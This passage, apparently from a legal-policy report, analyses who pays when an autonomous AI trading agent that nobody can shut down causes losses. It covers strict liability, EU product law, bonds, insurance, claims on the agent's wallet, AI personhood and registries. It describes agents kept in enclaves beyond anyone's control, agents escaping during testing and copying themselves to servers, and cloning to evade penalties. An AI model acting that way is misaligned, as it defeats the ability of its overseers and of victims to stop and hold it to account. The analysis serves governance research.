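where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. With the stop function, this comes to $50,000 + 0.01 × $200,000 = $52,000 a year. Without it, the figure is only 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000. The stop function reduces his expected payments by 0.04 × $200,000 = $8,000 and costs $50,000, so he does without it.

The deployer's wealth therefore determines whether strict liability works as Shavell's basic model predicts. The next table repeats the calculation for deployers with different amounts of money.

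| Deployer's wealth | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1 million | Runs the agent without the stop function | Runs the agent without the stop function |
| $1 million to $1.25 million | Runs it with the stop function | Runs it without the stop function |
| $1.25 million to $4.125 million | Runs it with the stop function | Runs it with the stop function |
| Above $4.125 million | Runs it with the stop function | Does not run it |

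In the second row, strict liability leads to less care than negligence. A careful deployer escapes all liability under negligence, which is worth more to him than the modest reduction in risk that care brings under strict liability. This happens only within a narrow range in this example, but it shows that strict liability does not always lead to more care.

A deployer who is hard to identify, like one who cannot pay, has less financial reason to install a stop function. Suppose a deployer could pay the full $10 million but victims have only a 10 per cent chance of identifying him. The stop function would then reduce his expected payments by $40,000 a year, which is less than it costs. Installing it would save him money only if the chance of being identified were above 12.5 per cent.

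*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Deployers probably know more about their own agents than a regulator does, which favours liability, but the chance that they can't pay or won't be sued weighs heavily against relying on liability alone.

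### The European Union's new product law

The most important strict-liability law for AI applies mainly to the people who make software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers argued over whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and a recital (an explanatory note in the preamble) treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

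The Directive covers products first placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Each of the EU's 27 member states has to turn it into national law, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government still had not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the Directive itself to sue a private company.

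The law does not cover most deployers. A person who launches somebody else's agent without changing it is a user, and Januschewsky likewise thinks that using AI software internally does not make a business its manufacturer. But the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for his own use, and a product can enter service when someone first uses it commercially. A deployer could therefore count as a manufacturer if he wrote his own trading agent and ran it as a business, or if he substantially modified another company's agent and then put it into service.

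Even then, the Directive would not compensate the victims in the worked example. It covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of private data. A recital excludes pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from any of these harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that JPMorgan leaves its AI agent's losses with the customer, and that the Directive does not change this.

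The Directive might still cover one kind of financial harm. If an agent wiped a private computer and destroyed the only copy of the owner's private key, the owner would have lost data. The Directive also covers material losses that result from the destruction of data, which could arguably include the value of the tokens she could no longer access, though no court has yet decided this.

#### Whether giving up control helps the manufacturer

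Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates that are still within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or can supply updates directly or through somebody else. A developer who could still update a rogue agent but chose not to could therefore still be liable.

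Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees a single principle behind these provisions, that liability should follow control. This makes sense for cars and phones, whose makers can now alter them years after the sale. For a developer who can choose whether to keep control, it creates the same temptation as a negligence rule aimed at whoever can stop the agent. Giving up the ability to update the software helps him in two ways:

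- He can again use the defence that the defect arose later.
- He has less to fear from advances in knowledge. Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the best scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. If control ends at launch, so does the period that counts. Covington (2025) lists Germany, the Netherlands and seven other countries that have opted to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

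Neither defence helps much if the defect was there from the start and the developer could have discovered it. If the absence of a stop function is a defect at all, it is one of this kind. The European Union's recitals also provide that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A developer who gave up control would therefore have a stronger defence against a claim about a later fault in the software than against a claim that he should not have released an agent without a stop function.

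The claimant would still have to prove that the missing function made the agent defective. Wagner argues that for design defects, this question is close to one of negligence, because courts have to compare the cost of a safety measure with the risk it removes. On that approach, the victims' claim would again depend on the Hand formula, which favours them if the agent had no stop function. But an agent that had the function and caused harm anyway might not be defective. Mackey identifies the same gap in EU law when a non-defective agent acts independently and causes harm.

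The Directive makes proof easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect, causation, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

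Another European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may limit the benefits of giving up control. *Recital 31*, in its preamble, treats the Act's duties to provide security updates as a complement to product liability. A developer who sells an agent that nobody can update may struggle to meet those duties. If a developer breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, courts presume that the product was defective.

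The developer of a long-lived agent also benefits from the time limit on claims, which normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. An unstoppable agent could run for longer than that. Under the Directive's recitals, the period starts again if the AI system substantially changes itself through continuous learning. But the Directive does not clearly identify who would be liable for the changed version if the original manufacturer no longer had any control over it.

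#### Free software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent's code on a public repository is therefore exempt. But a company that sells a product containing the same code is responsible for the free parts as well as its own because, as Wagner explains, the exemption protects a group of people rather than a type of product.

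It is less clear whether the exemption covers a developer who gives the software away but takes a share of what the agents earn, as in the dual-wallet design. The European Union's recitals treat software as commercial if the supplier charges a price for it, and a share of the profits looks much like a price. Januschewsky suspects that even a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption.

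### Who would pay under the proposals for AI

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for the "operators" of AI systems, a rule aimed at deployers. Wagner reports that the European Commission, after some internal disagreement, decided to reform manufacturers' liability instead. He thinks that was right because digital technology moves control from users to manufacturers. This reasoning fits an unstoppable agent poorly, since neither the user nor the manufacturer may have any control left. The Parliament's proposal would have had a related weakness, because it placed liability on the person in control of the system's operation.

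The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have given claimants better access to evidence and allowed courts to presume fault or causation in some cases, but it would not have introduced strict liability. Its withdrawal therefore mainly affects victims who have to prove carelessness, including those with purely financial losses.

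Some members of the European Parliament want to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right said the existing AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before a system goes on the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

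American proposals differ in whom they would make pay:

| Proposal | Who would pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Weil (2024) | Mainly the developer | When an advanced AI system causes harm of the kind that made it abnormally dangerous |
| Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) | The people and companies that design, deploy or use the system | When its behaviour falls short of an objective legal standard |
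| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 (2025) | The developer | When the system injures a non-user by conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it |
| AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill (2025) | The developer, or a deployer who substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system | When a defective AI product causes harm |

Weil, a law professor, would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. He recognises that no company could pay for the largest disasters, so he would let courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. If the trading agent caused a $50,000 loss while its deployer still had money, he might then have to pay more than $50,000. This would put more of his $200,000 toward damages, but he could not pay more than he owns.

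Ayres and Balkin compare AI systems to risky agents that have no intentions, so they argue that courts should judge an AI system's behaviour by objective standards and hold the people behind it responsible. The standard could be strict liability or reasonable care, depending on the area of law. The Rhode Island bill uses a similar comparison with human behaviour. Such a comparison could leave the trading agent's victims with nothing, because a human who loses other people's money simply by trading badly in an open market usually commits no legal wrong against them.

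Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), draws on the law and economics of people who act for others. He argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring them and rewarding good work, may fail with AI agents that act quickly and in ways people cannot follow. He includes liability among the principles for governing AI agents but does not propose that the same party pay in every case.

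California has already passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### Objections to making the deployer pay

Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage people from publishing open software. A volunteer who gives away an agent's code earns nothing from it and cannot choose who uses it. If he had to pay for every harmful use, he would probably stop publishing, whereas a large company could treat the payments as a business expense. Making the deployer liable answers much of this objection, because the volunteer did not fund the agent or set it running.

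That answer is less satisfactory when the deployer is poor or anonymous. The publisher may then be the only person victims can find, and exempting him leaves them uncompensated. A legislature could limit the exemption to people who do not share in the agent's earnings. It could also exclude software whose main purpose is to prevent anyone from stopping an agent from the exemption, but that line would be hard to draw because privacy tools and secure wallets use some of the same techniques.

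Another objection is that strict liability punishes careful people. A deployer might pay for a good stop function, watch the agent closely and still lose everything he owns. Supporters can reply that an award of damages is not a finding of blame, and that whoever profits from a risk should also bear its cost. Care still lowers the deployer's expected payments, but for someone with $200,000 the saving is far too small to cover the cost of the care.

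*The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises a related doubt about developers, who are already trying to make their systems safe and may be unable to do much more. Strict liability could still affect whether they release a system. If no available precaution makes an agent safe enough, the rule's main benefit is that someone who can pay damages may decide not to launch it.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European Parliament who opposes new liability rules, says the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Act may prevent some harm, but as Mackey points out, it does not settle who is responsible after harm occurs. A company could comply with it fully, and a victim would still need some other basis for a claim.

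### Strict liability in the four cases

In case (a), where the deployer is known, solvent and within reach, strict liability makes the victims' claim much simpler. Strict liability matters most if the deployer kept the stop function and monitored the agent properly, because a negligence claim would then probably fail. The victims could still collect only 2 per cent of their loss. They would also need a statute that covered financial harm, since none of the traditional models clearly does.

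The rule has a smaller advantage in case (b). If the deployer has died, his victims can claim against his estate without reconstructing what he knew. But an insolvent deployer cannot pay, and a foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment. European law partly solves this cross-border problem for commercial software by making the importer liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It has no equivalent for an individual who deploys an agent from another country.

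Strict liability for deployers achieves almost nothing in case (c), because the victims have nobody to sue. If a business sold the agent software, the Directive may give victims a defendant, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. If the deployer downloaded free code from a volunteer, victims cannot sue under the Directive either.

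In case (d) there is no deployer, so a rule that applies only to deployers does not cover the agent. A rule like Weil's would cover the developer, who might well be rich enough for Shavell's argument to hold. The Product Liability Directive probably would not cover the developer, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That defence fits an agent that escaped during testing well, so van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing and development is particularly important here.

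## Bonds, insurance and claims on the agent's own assets

A deployer who owns $200,000 saves money by leaving out a $50,000 stop function, and he can pay only 2 per cent of a $10 million loss. A legislature could address both problems by requiring him to post a bond or buy insurance before launch. If he did neither, his victims might still try to claim the money the agent holds.

### How large a bond would have to be

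A bond is money that the deployer, or someone backing him, places with a third party before launch and loses if the agent does harm. The stop function lowers the yearly chance of the loss by four percentage points, so each year it saves the deployer 4 per cent of whatever he stands to lose. It is worth its cost to him if

**0.04 × ($200,000 + bond) ≥ $50,000**

The smallest bond that meets this condition is $1.05 million. Victims could then collect $1.25 million at most, or 12.5 per cent of their loss. Covering the whole loss would take a bond of $9.8 million.

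The formula treats the bond as money on top of the deployer's own $200,000. If he paid the bond out of his savings, he would have no more at stake than before, so he needs a backer. The backer would have to make the stop function a condition of the deal, because the deployer would still risk only $200,000. After the cost of the stop function and the expected losses, the agent would earn $28,750 a year. That is about 2.7 per cent of $1.05 million, which is little to offer a backer for tying up the money unless the bond also earns interest.

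A bond requirement would therefore keep many small deployers out. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, regards this as both the main benefit and the main drawback of such rules, because they exclude the people who take the least care but also some who would do more good than harm. In his model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because someone whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives. In the worked example, a $9.8 million bond would prevent the launch, just as strict liability does when the deployer can pay for the whole loss.

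Shavell assumes that care changes only the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that it changes the size of the harm, and find that banning judgment-proof people from the activity entirely can then be the best policy. A stop function probably affects both the probability and the size of the harm, since halting an agent partway through a run of bad trades reduces the loss.

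It is also hard to decide how long the bond for an unstoppable agent should last. The deployer could reasonably expect his money back once the agent stops, but he may be unable to prove that it has stopped for good. If one accident uses up the bond and nobody tops it up, no regulator can suspend the agent, so it keeps running without a bond.

### Who decides that a deposit is forfeited

A smart contract can hold the bond and pay it out automatically. Ethereum does something similar with its validators, who must each lock up a deposit. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, anyone can submit the two signatures, and the network destroys part of the deposit. The signatures prove the breach, so nobody has to judge the case.

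Most harm leaves no such proof on a blockchain. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a way to supply some. They note that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 generally limit liability to twelve months of fees, and that customers often depend on the company's own records to prove a claim. Their scheme works like this:

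1. The company that runs an agent registers specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list, and deposits money in a smart contract.
2. Software around the agent logs its actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log, so that nobody can secretly change it later.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a deposit of her own, which she loses if the claim fails.
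4. The company has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If it does not, or if the log fails to match the fingerprints, the user wins.
5. The verifier checks the log against the promise, and the contract pays or refuses.

Payment is automatic, but a verifier that both sides must trust decides whether it is due. In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. Changing the agents' software to record permissions in a structured form raised this to 79.8 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent.

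This design would do little for the trading agent's victims. A program can check whether the agent kept a promise never to trade more than $100,000 a day, but not whether it kept a promise to trade sensibly. Only people registered as claimants for a session with the agent can file a claim, which excludes strangers who lost money in the same market. The three-day rule also assumes that someone is available to respond. If the deployer has died or abandoned the agent, registered claimants could empty the deposit with false claims.

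*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system in which a claimant states what she is owed and puts down a deposit. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the claim by putting down a deposit too. If nobody does so in time, the smart contract pays the claim. Arbitrators decide claims that cannot be settled from the records. The system depends on people checking claims for profit. If the two deposits are equal and checking costs almost nothing, a challenge is worthwhile only when the claim is more likely to be false than true.

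In a simulated test on a database, the scheme cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain adds protection against an escrow holder who refuses to pay. The scheme excludes leaked data, physical harm and irreversible transfers, and irreversible transfers would make up almost all of the trading agent's loss.

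A smart contract learns about outside events through an oracle, a service that brings in data from elsewhere. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show which website the data came from but not whether the website is right. For a disputed $10 million loss, a court's judgment would be the most reliable input. The contract could name a court whose signature releases the bond. Judges would still need time to decide fault and causation, but the victims would not then have to pursue the deployer for payment.

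### Compulsory insurance

An insurance premium is easier to afford than a bond, because the deployer pays only for the risk rather than putting up the whole sum. A fair premium equals the expected loss. For full cover in the worked example, that is $500,000 a year without the stop function and $100,000 with it. If the insurer can see whether the deployer keeps the function, spending $50,000 on it lowers the deployer's premium by $400,000. But the agent earns $91,250 a year, so its profits would not cover even the lower premium.

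A smaller requirement would let him go ahead. If the law required his assets and insurance to total between $1.25 million and $4.125 million, he would keep the stop function and still make money, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. Cover of $1.05 million, for example, would cost $10,500 a year with the function and $52,500 without it. The requirement would give a poor deployer the same incentives that strict liability gives a richer one.

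This works only if the insurer can observe how careful a deployer is. Otherwise, as Shavell shows, careful and careless deployers pay the same premium, and an insured deployer has less to lose than an uninsured one. A bond may then be the better rule. Remote attestation could show an insurer that an agent's code contains a stop function, but not that anyone is watching the agent and ready to use it. If a driver stops paying and the insurer cancels the policy, the police can take the car off the road, but an unstoppable agent goes on trading after its policy is cancelled. Its deployer would have to buy cover in advance for as long as the agent might run, and nobody knows how long that is.

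People who can't pay damages have little reason to buy liability insurance, so a legislature has to require it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) supports requiring AI companies to buy it for this reason, but only for catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He accepts that insurance cannot control deliberate attacks, so it would not stop someone from launching an agent to steal.

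The best evidence for compulsory cover comes from Texas, which in 2001 made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental record then improved substantially and that they produced less. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, large drillers hardly changed, while the small ones with the worst records left the market. Theory predicts this result for judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. The comparison with agents is limited because an oil well stays in one place, where inspectors can find it, whereas an agent may move.

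### What insurers sell and exclude

Until recently, many business policies covered losses caused by AI because they did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" to the hacking losses that insurers covered unintentionally twenty years ago, before they wrote exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own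 exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such forms.

These exclusions matter less for the trading agent because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses anyway. Its victims would be more likely to recover their losses under a professional or cyber policy. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under the usual definitions.

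Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Reuters lists Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover problems such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on a stand-alone policy at $50 million, five times the loss in the worked example, so the size of the loss is not the main obstacle to insuring the agent.

Agents that no one can shut down are hard to insure because insurers want some control over what they insure. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions and pay for the losses that remain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) turns records of what agents do into the loss figures needed to price an insurance contract. An agent in an enclave may produce no records that an insurer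 can read, and its deployer has given up the power to block its actions.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying AI model. Three companies supply over 80 per cent of the market, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Excluding these losses is prudent for insurers, but it would leave victims without cover for one of the more likely causes of a bad trade.

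### How cars, tankers and reactors are covered

Compulsory insurance already works for several dangerous activities, and in each of them the authorities can stop anyone who has not bought it.

| | Who must be insured | What happens when that cover is not enough | How the authorities enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (UK) | Anyone who drives on a road | The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, pays victims of uninsured and untraced drivers | Police check number plates and seize uninsured cars |
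| Oil tankers (international conventions) | The registered owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil | A fund paid for by companies that receive oil by sea adds more, up to a limit | Ports turn away ships without a certificate |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | The operator, for about $500 million per site | All reactor operators contribute to a shared pool | The regulator can refuse or withdraw a licence |

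The British arrangement for untraced drivers is the most relevant to an anonymous deployer. A similar fund could pay the trading agent's victims even if no one knew who launched the agent. However, insured deployers would have to pay for the fund through their premiums, which is fair and affordable only if most deployers are insured. Most drivers have insurance, but most people who choose to launch unstoppable agents might well go without it.

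The nuclear pool suits a small group of rich and well-known companies, so it would be a better model for AI developers than for deployers. Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover societal-scale losses, including those from AI systems that escape control.

### Suing the agent's money

If there is no bond or insurance policy, the agent's wallet may hold the only money a claimant can collect. Courts have long allowed claims against things as well as people. For example, an unpaid fuel supplier can ask a court to arrest the ship it supplied. A court officer detains the ship in port, and the owner can free it by offering security. Otherwise, the court sells the ship and pays the creditors from the proceeds, even if the owner never appears in court.

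Civil forfeiture also lets the government sue property itself when that property is connected with crime. In *The Palmyra* (1827), a US Supreme Court case about a ship accused of piracy, Justice Joseph Story wrote that "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender". The government therefore did not have to convict the owner first. Modern cases still name the property as the defendant, as in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*.

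Neither procedure fits the trading agent under current law. Forfeiture requires a crime, and bad trading is not a crime. Forfeited property also goes to the government, although victims can apply for a share. Ship arrest is a maritime law procedure. A legislature could create an equivalent right over an agent's wallet, so that victims could claim against the wallet without finding out who owned it.

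Victims with a claim on an agent's own assets would still need someone who could move the money. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers, because it had obtained the private key. If the only copy of the key is in an enclave, a court can declare that the money belongs to the victims but cannot transfer it unless investigators extract the key or an exchange or stablecoin issuer cooperates. A developer could write the agent to pay any judgment signed by a named court, but a developer who wanted to avoid liability would not.

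The agent's own assets would cover little of the loss in any case. The wallet holds at most $30,000, or 0.3 per cent of the loss, and probably less, because the agent trades with this money and its trading has just gone wrong. If a court also seized the agent's daily surplus, making up the rest would take almost 110 years, and the victims would depend on the agent that harmed them continuing to make money.

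#### Whether anyone owns the money

A deployer might try to extend *Van Loon*'s reasoning about ownerless contracts to the agent's wallet. The deployer would argue that no person can use the money or keep others away from it, because only the agent has the key and an agent is not a person. If the money were not property, a court would have nothing to seize.

The argument is weak, because a thing can be owned even if nobody can reach it today. Gold in a sunken ship may be out of reach for centuries, but courts still decide who owns it when a salvage company brings it up. The argument is stronger for money locked in an immutable contract that will never release it to anyone.

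It is harder to say who owns the money. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, writes that under US law an AI system can manage assets but cannot own them. A gift needs a recipient who can own it, so a deployer who "gives" $30,000 to an agent has arguably given it to nobody and still owns it. His creditors could then claim it in an ordinary lawsuit. He would have trouble arguing that he had abandoned it, because abandonment requires intending to give something up for good, and he receives $250 a day from it. Ownership is much less clear when an agent has escaped and earned its own money, so a claim against the wallet itself would be more useful in that case.

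### Making the agent a legal person

Another way to attach assets to an agent is to let it own them. Companies aren't human either, but they already own assets, and their creditors can sue them. Roman law had something similar in the *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed with his master's permission. The master's liability for the slave's dealings could be limited to the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a digital version, in which each agent would need registered capital or insurance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies for AI agents, called "A-corps", which would own property and be listed in a public registry.

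Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might already allow something close to this. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, transfers assets to it and then resigns as its only member, leaving the company to continue with no human members. Under many state laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that a well-drafted agreement could avoid this. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept the arrangement.

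Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned against the possibility in a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*. A company run by software could not go to prison and might not care about losing its assets, so he expected it to be especially useful to criminals. He also thought that governments would struggle to prevent such companies, because states and countries compete for company registrations and a company needs only one of them to register it.

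Legislators have mostly moved away from giving AI legal personality. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny personhood to AI. These laws may not prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the legal person is the company and not the software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing a company, which addresses the arrangement more directly.

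The most serious objection to legal personality is that it protects the people behind the agent. If the deployer puts the trading agent and its $30,000 into a company, victims normally cannot reach his own $200,000, so the most they can recover falls from 2.3 per cent of their loss to 0.3 per cent. He also loses the little reason he had to keep a stop function.

Supporters reply that the law can require a minimum amount of capital. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose combining limited liability with compulsory insurance for the same reason. A capital requirement is a good answer if the minimum is high enough. Since claimants could no longer reach the deployer's own savings, the company would need $1.25 million to make the stop function worthwhile and $10 million to cover the whole loss. The company would also have to keep this money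 out of the agent's control, because an agent that trades with its capital can lose it in the same accident that harms others. Capital set aside this way is effectively a bond, which a legislature can require without creating a new kind of legal person.

A legislature could also make the agent liable in addition to its deployer, so that victims keep their claim against the deployer. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes starting with the human sponsor's liability and moving gradually to insurance and deposits, partly because sponsors who bear the full liability will keep tight control of their agents. If an agent can lose $10 million of other people's money, that tight control seems a reason to keep the sponsor liable.

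Registered capital would also do little against agents that can copy themselves. After a penalty, such an agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares to a "phoenix company" that goes bankrupt and reopens under a new name. The market would not reliably exclude agents without capital either. *How to Count AIs* notes that customers can insist on dealing with a registered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no such choice.

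### Payment in the four cases

The table assumes that the law requires either a $1.05 million bond or insurance for the same amount.

| Case | Bond or insurance | The agent's own money |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deployer known, solvent and within reach | Up to $1.05 million, plus his $200,000 | Up to $30,000, if anyone can move it |
| (b) Deployer known, but insolvent, dead or abroad | Up to $1.05 million, if he complied before launch | Up to $30,000, though his other creditors may compete for it |
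| (c) Deployer never identified | Probably nothing, unless a fund covers untraced deployers | Up to $30,000, through a claim against the wallet |
| (d) Agent escaped its developer | Nothing, unless the law also covers developers | $30,000 plus the surplus, or up to $121,250 after a year |

Security of this kind makes the most difference in case (b), because the money is available even if the deployer is not. In case (c), an anonymous deployer could post a bond on a blockchain but could not easily take out insurance without giving his name. He would have a reason to post a bond only if exchanges or computing providers refused to deal with agents that had none.

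Case (d) calls for a rule requiring developers to insure their tests as well as their products. Trout gives a nearly identical example of a catastrophic accident, in which a model under test copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. An insurer covering the test could inspect the developer's security beforehand, while someone could still stop the agent.

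## Registering deployers and agents

An anonymous deployer can ignore a duty to buy insurance, and the victims have nobody to sue. A register would record who is behind an agent before it begins to act. Most rules that might stop an agent or compensate its victims need a named person to apply to, though registration alone would do neither. According to AI Frontiers, the infrastructure to identify and track today's agents is still lacking.

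### How a register would work

*How to Count AIs*, which proposes a national register of companies run by AI, borrows its method from the certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. For a single agent, the method would work roughly like this:

1. The deployer files his name, proof of identity and the agent's public key. This key is the partner of the agent's private key, and anyone can use it to check the agent's signature but not to forge one.
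2. The registrar checks who the deployer is and publishes the key, along with any limits on the agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per transaction.
3. When the agent wants to trade, the other party sends it a random number, which the agent signs with its private key.
4. The other party checks the signature against the published key and confirms that the entry is still valid and covers the transaction. Software can do this in a fraction of a second.
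5. The other party keeps the entry number. If the agent causes harm, a court can order the registrar to reveal the name behind it.

An agent with no entry fails at the fourth step, and the law must then define the other party's duties. *How to Count AIs* proposes requiring businesses to check, much as banks check new customers. It suggests a business that skipped the check could share liability for the harm.

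An agent that keeps its key in a secure enclave can still sign the random number, so a deployer can register an agent that he cannot control and no one can shut down. If the registrar cancels the entry, the agent keeps running and loses only the business of people who check the registry.

A valid signature proves that the signer holds the right key, but not that the program holding the key is the one the deployer registered. Someone could use a genuine identifier for a different agent, which Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call "instance spoofing" in *IDs for AI Systems*. Remote attestation can help because it ties a key to particular code, but it is only as reliable as the processor that signs the attestation.

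### Registering the deployer, the agent or the model

The word "register" covers several different lists, and each helps a victim in a different way.

| Entry for | What it helps a victim find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Whom to sue | It does not show which agent did the harm |
| The agent instance | Which agent acted and, through its entry, who deployed it | Copies may share a key, and an agent can take a new identity |
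| The model | Which developer built the model | Thousands of unrelated deployers may use the same model |

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of the most advanced models and registers of autonomous agents as separate projects. A register of models would help mainly when an agent has escaped from its developer, but would do little to identify someone who downloaded an open-weight model and used it to run an agent.

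In 2024, an account or access token could identify a user but could not track one agent across services. Chan and colleagues argued for registering each instance of an agent with its own identifier. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. The identifier would link to information such as past incidents and any other agents the instance had created. In one of their examples, a fraudster's agent creates helpers on several companies' systems, and each helper makes scam calls. If the telephone company records every helper's identifier, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

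They recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still accept agents without identifiers. They also left open how the scheme would cover agents that people run themselves on their own or rented machines, which include most unstoppable agents. As a model for this, they pointed to Let's Encrypt, a service that issues website certificates automatically. Automation would make registration easy, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, so a similar service for agents would not establish anyone's name.

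Later proposals rely more on pressure from the people an agent deals with. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect identifiers to spread if counterparties demand them, and warn that identifiers may be stolen. In 2024, Chaffer and colleagues proposed a global blockchain register with four tiers of risk and the strictest oversight for the most dangerous agents.

Copying makes it hard to say what counts as one agent. If 20 copies share a key, the register shows a single agent. If each copy needs its own entry, someone has to file it, but the deployer may not know the copy exists. *How to Count AIs* proposes registering a company instead. The company acts only when someone presents its digital certificate, so the number of copies working for it doesn't matter. Every such company must have identifiable human owners.

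### Registration as a reward

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, compares registering an agent to forming a company. A company does not exist until someone registers it, and the owners usually receive limited liability, which protects their personal savings from the company's creditors. His register has three tiers:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
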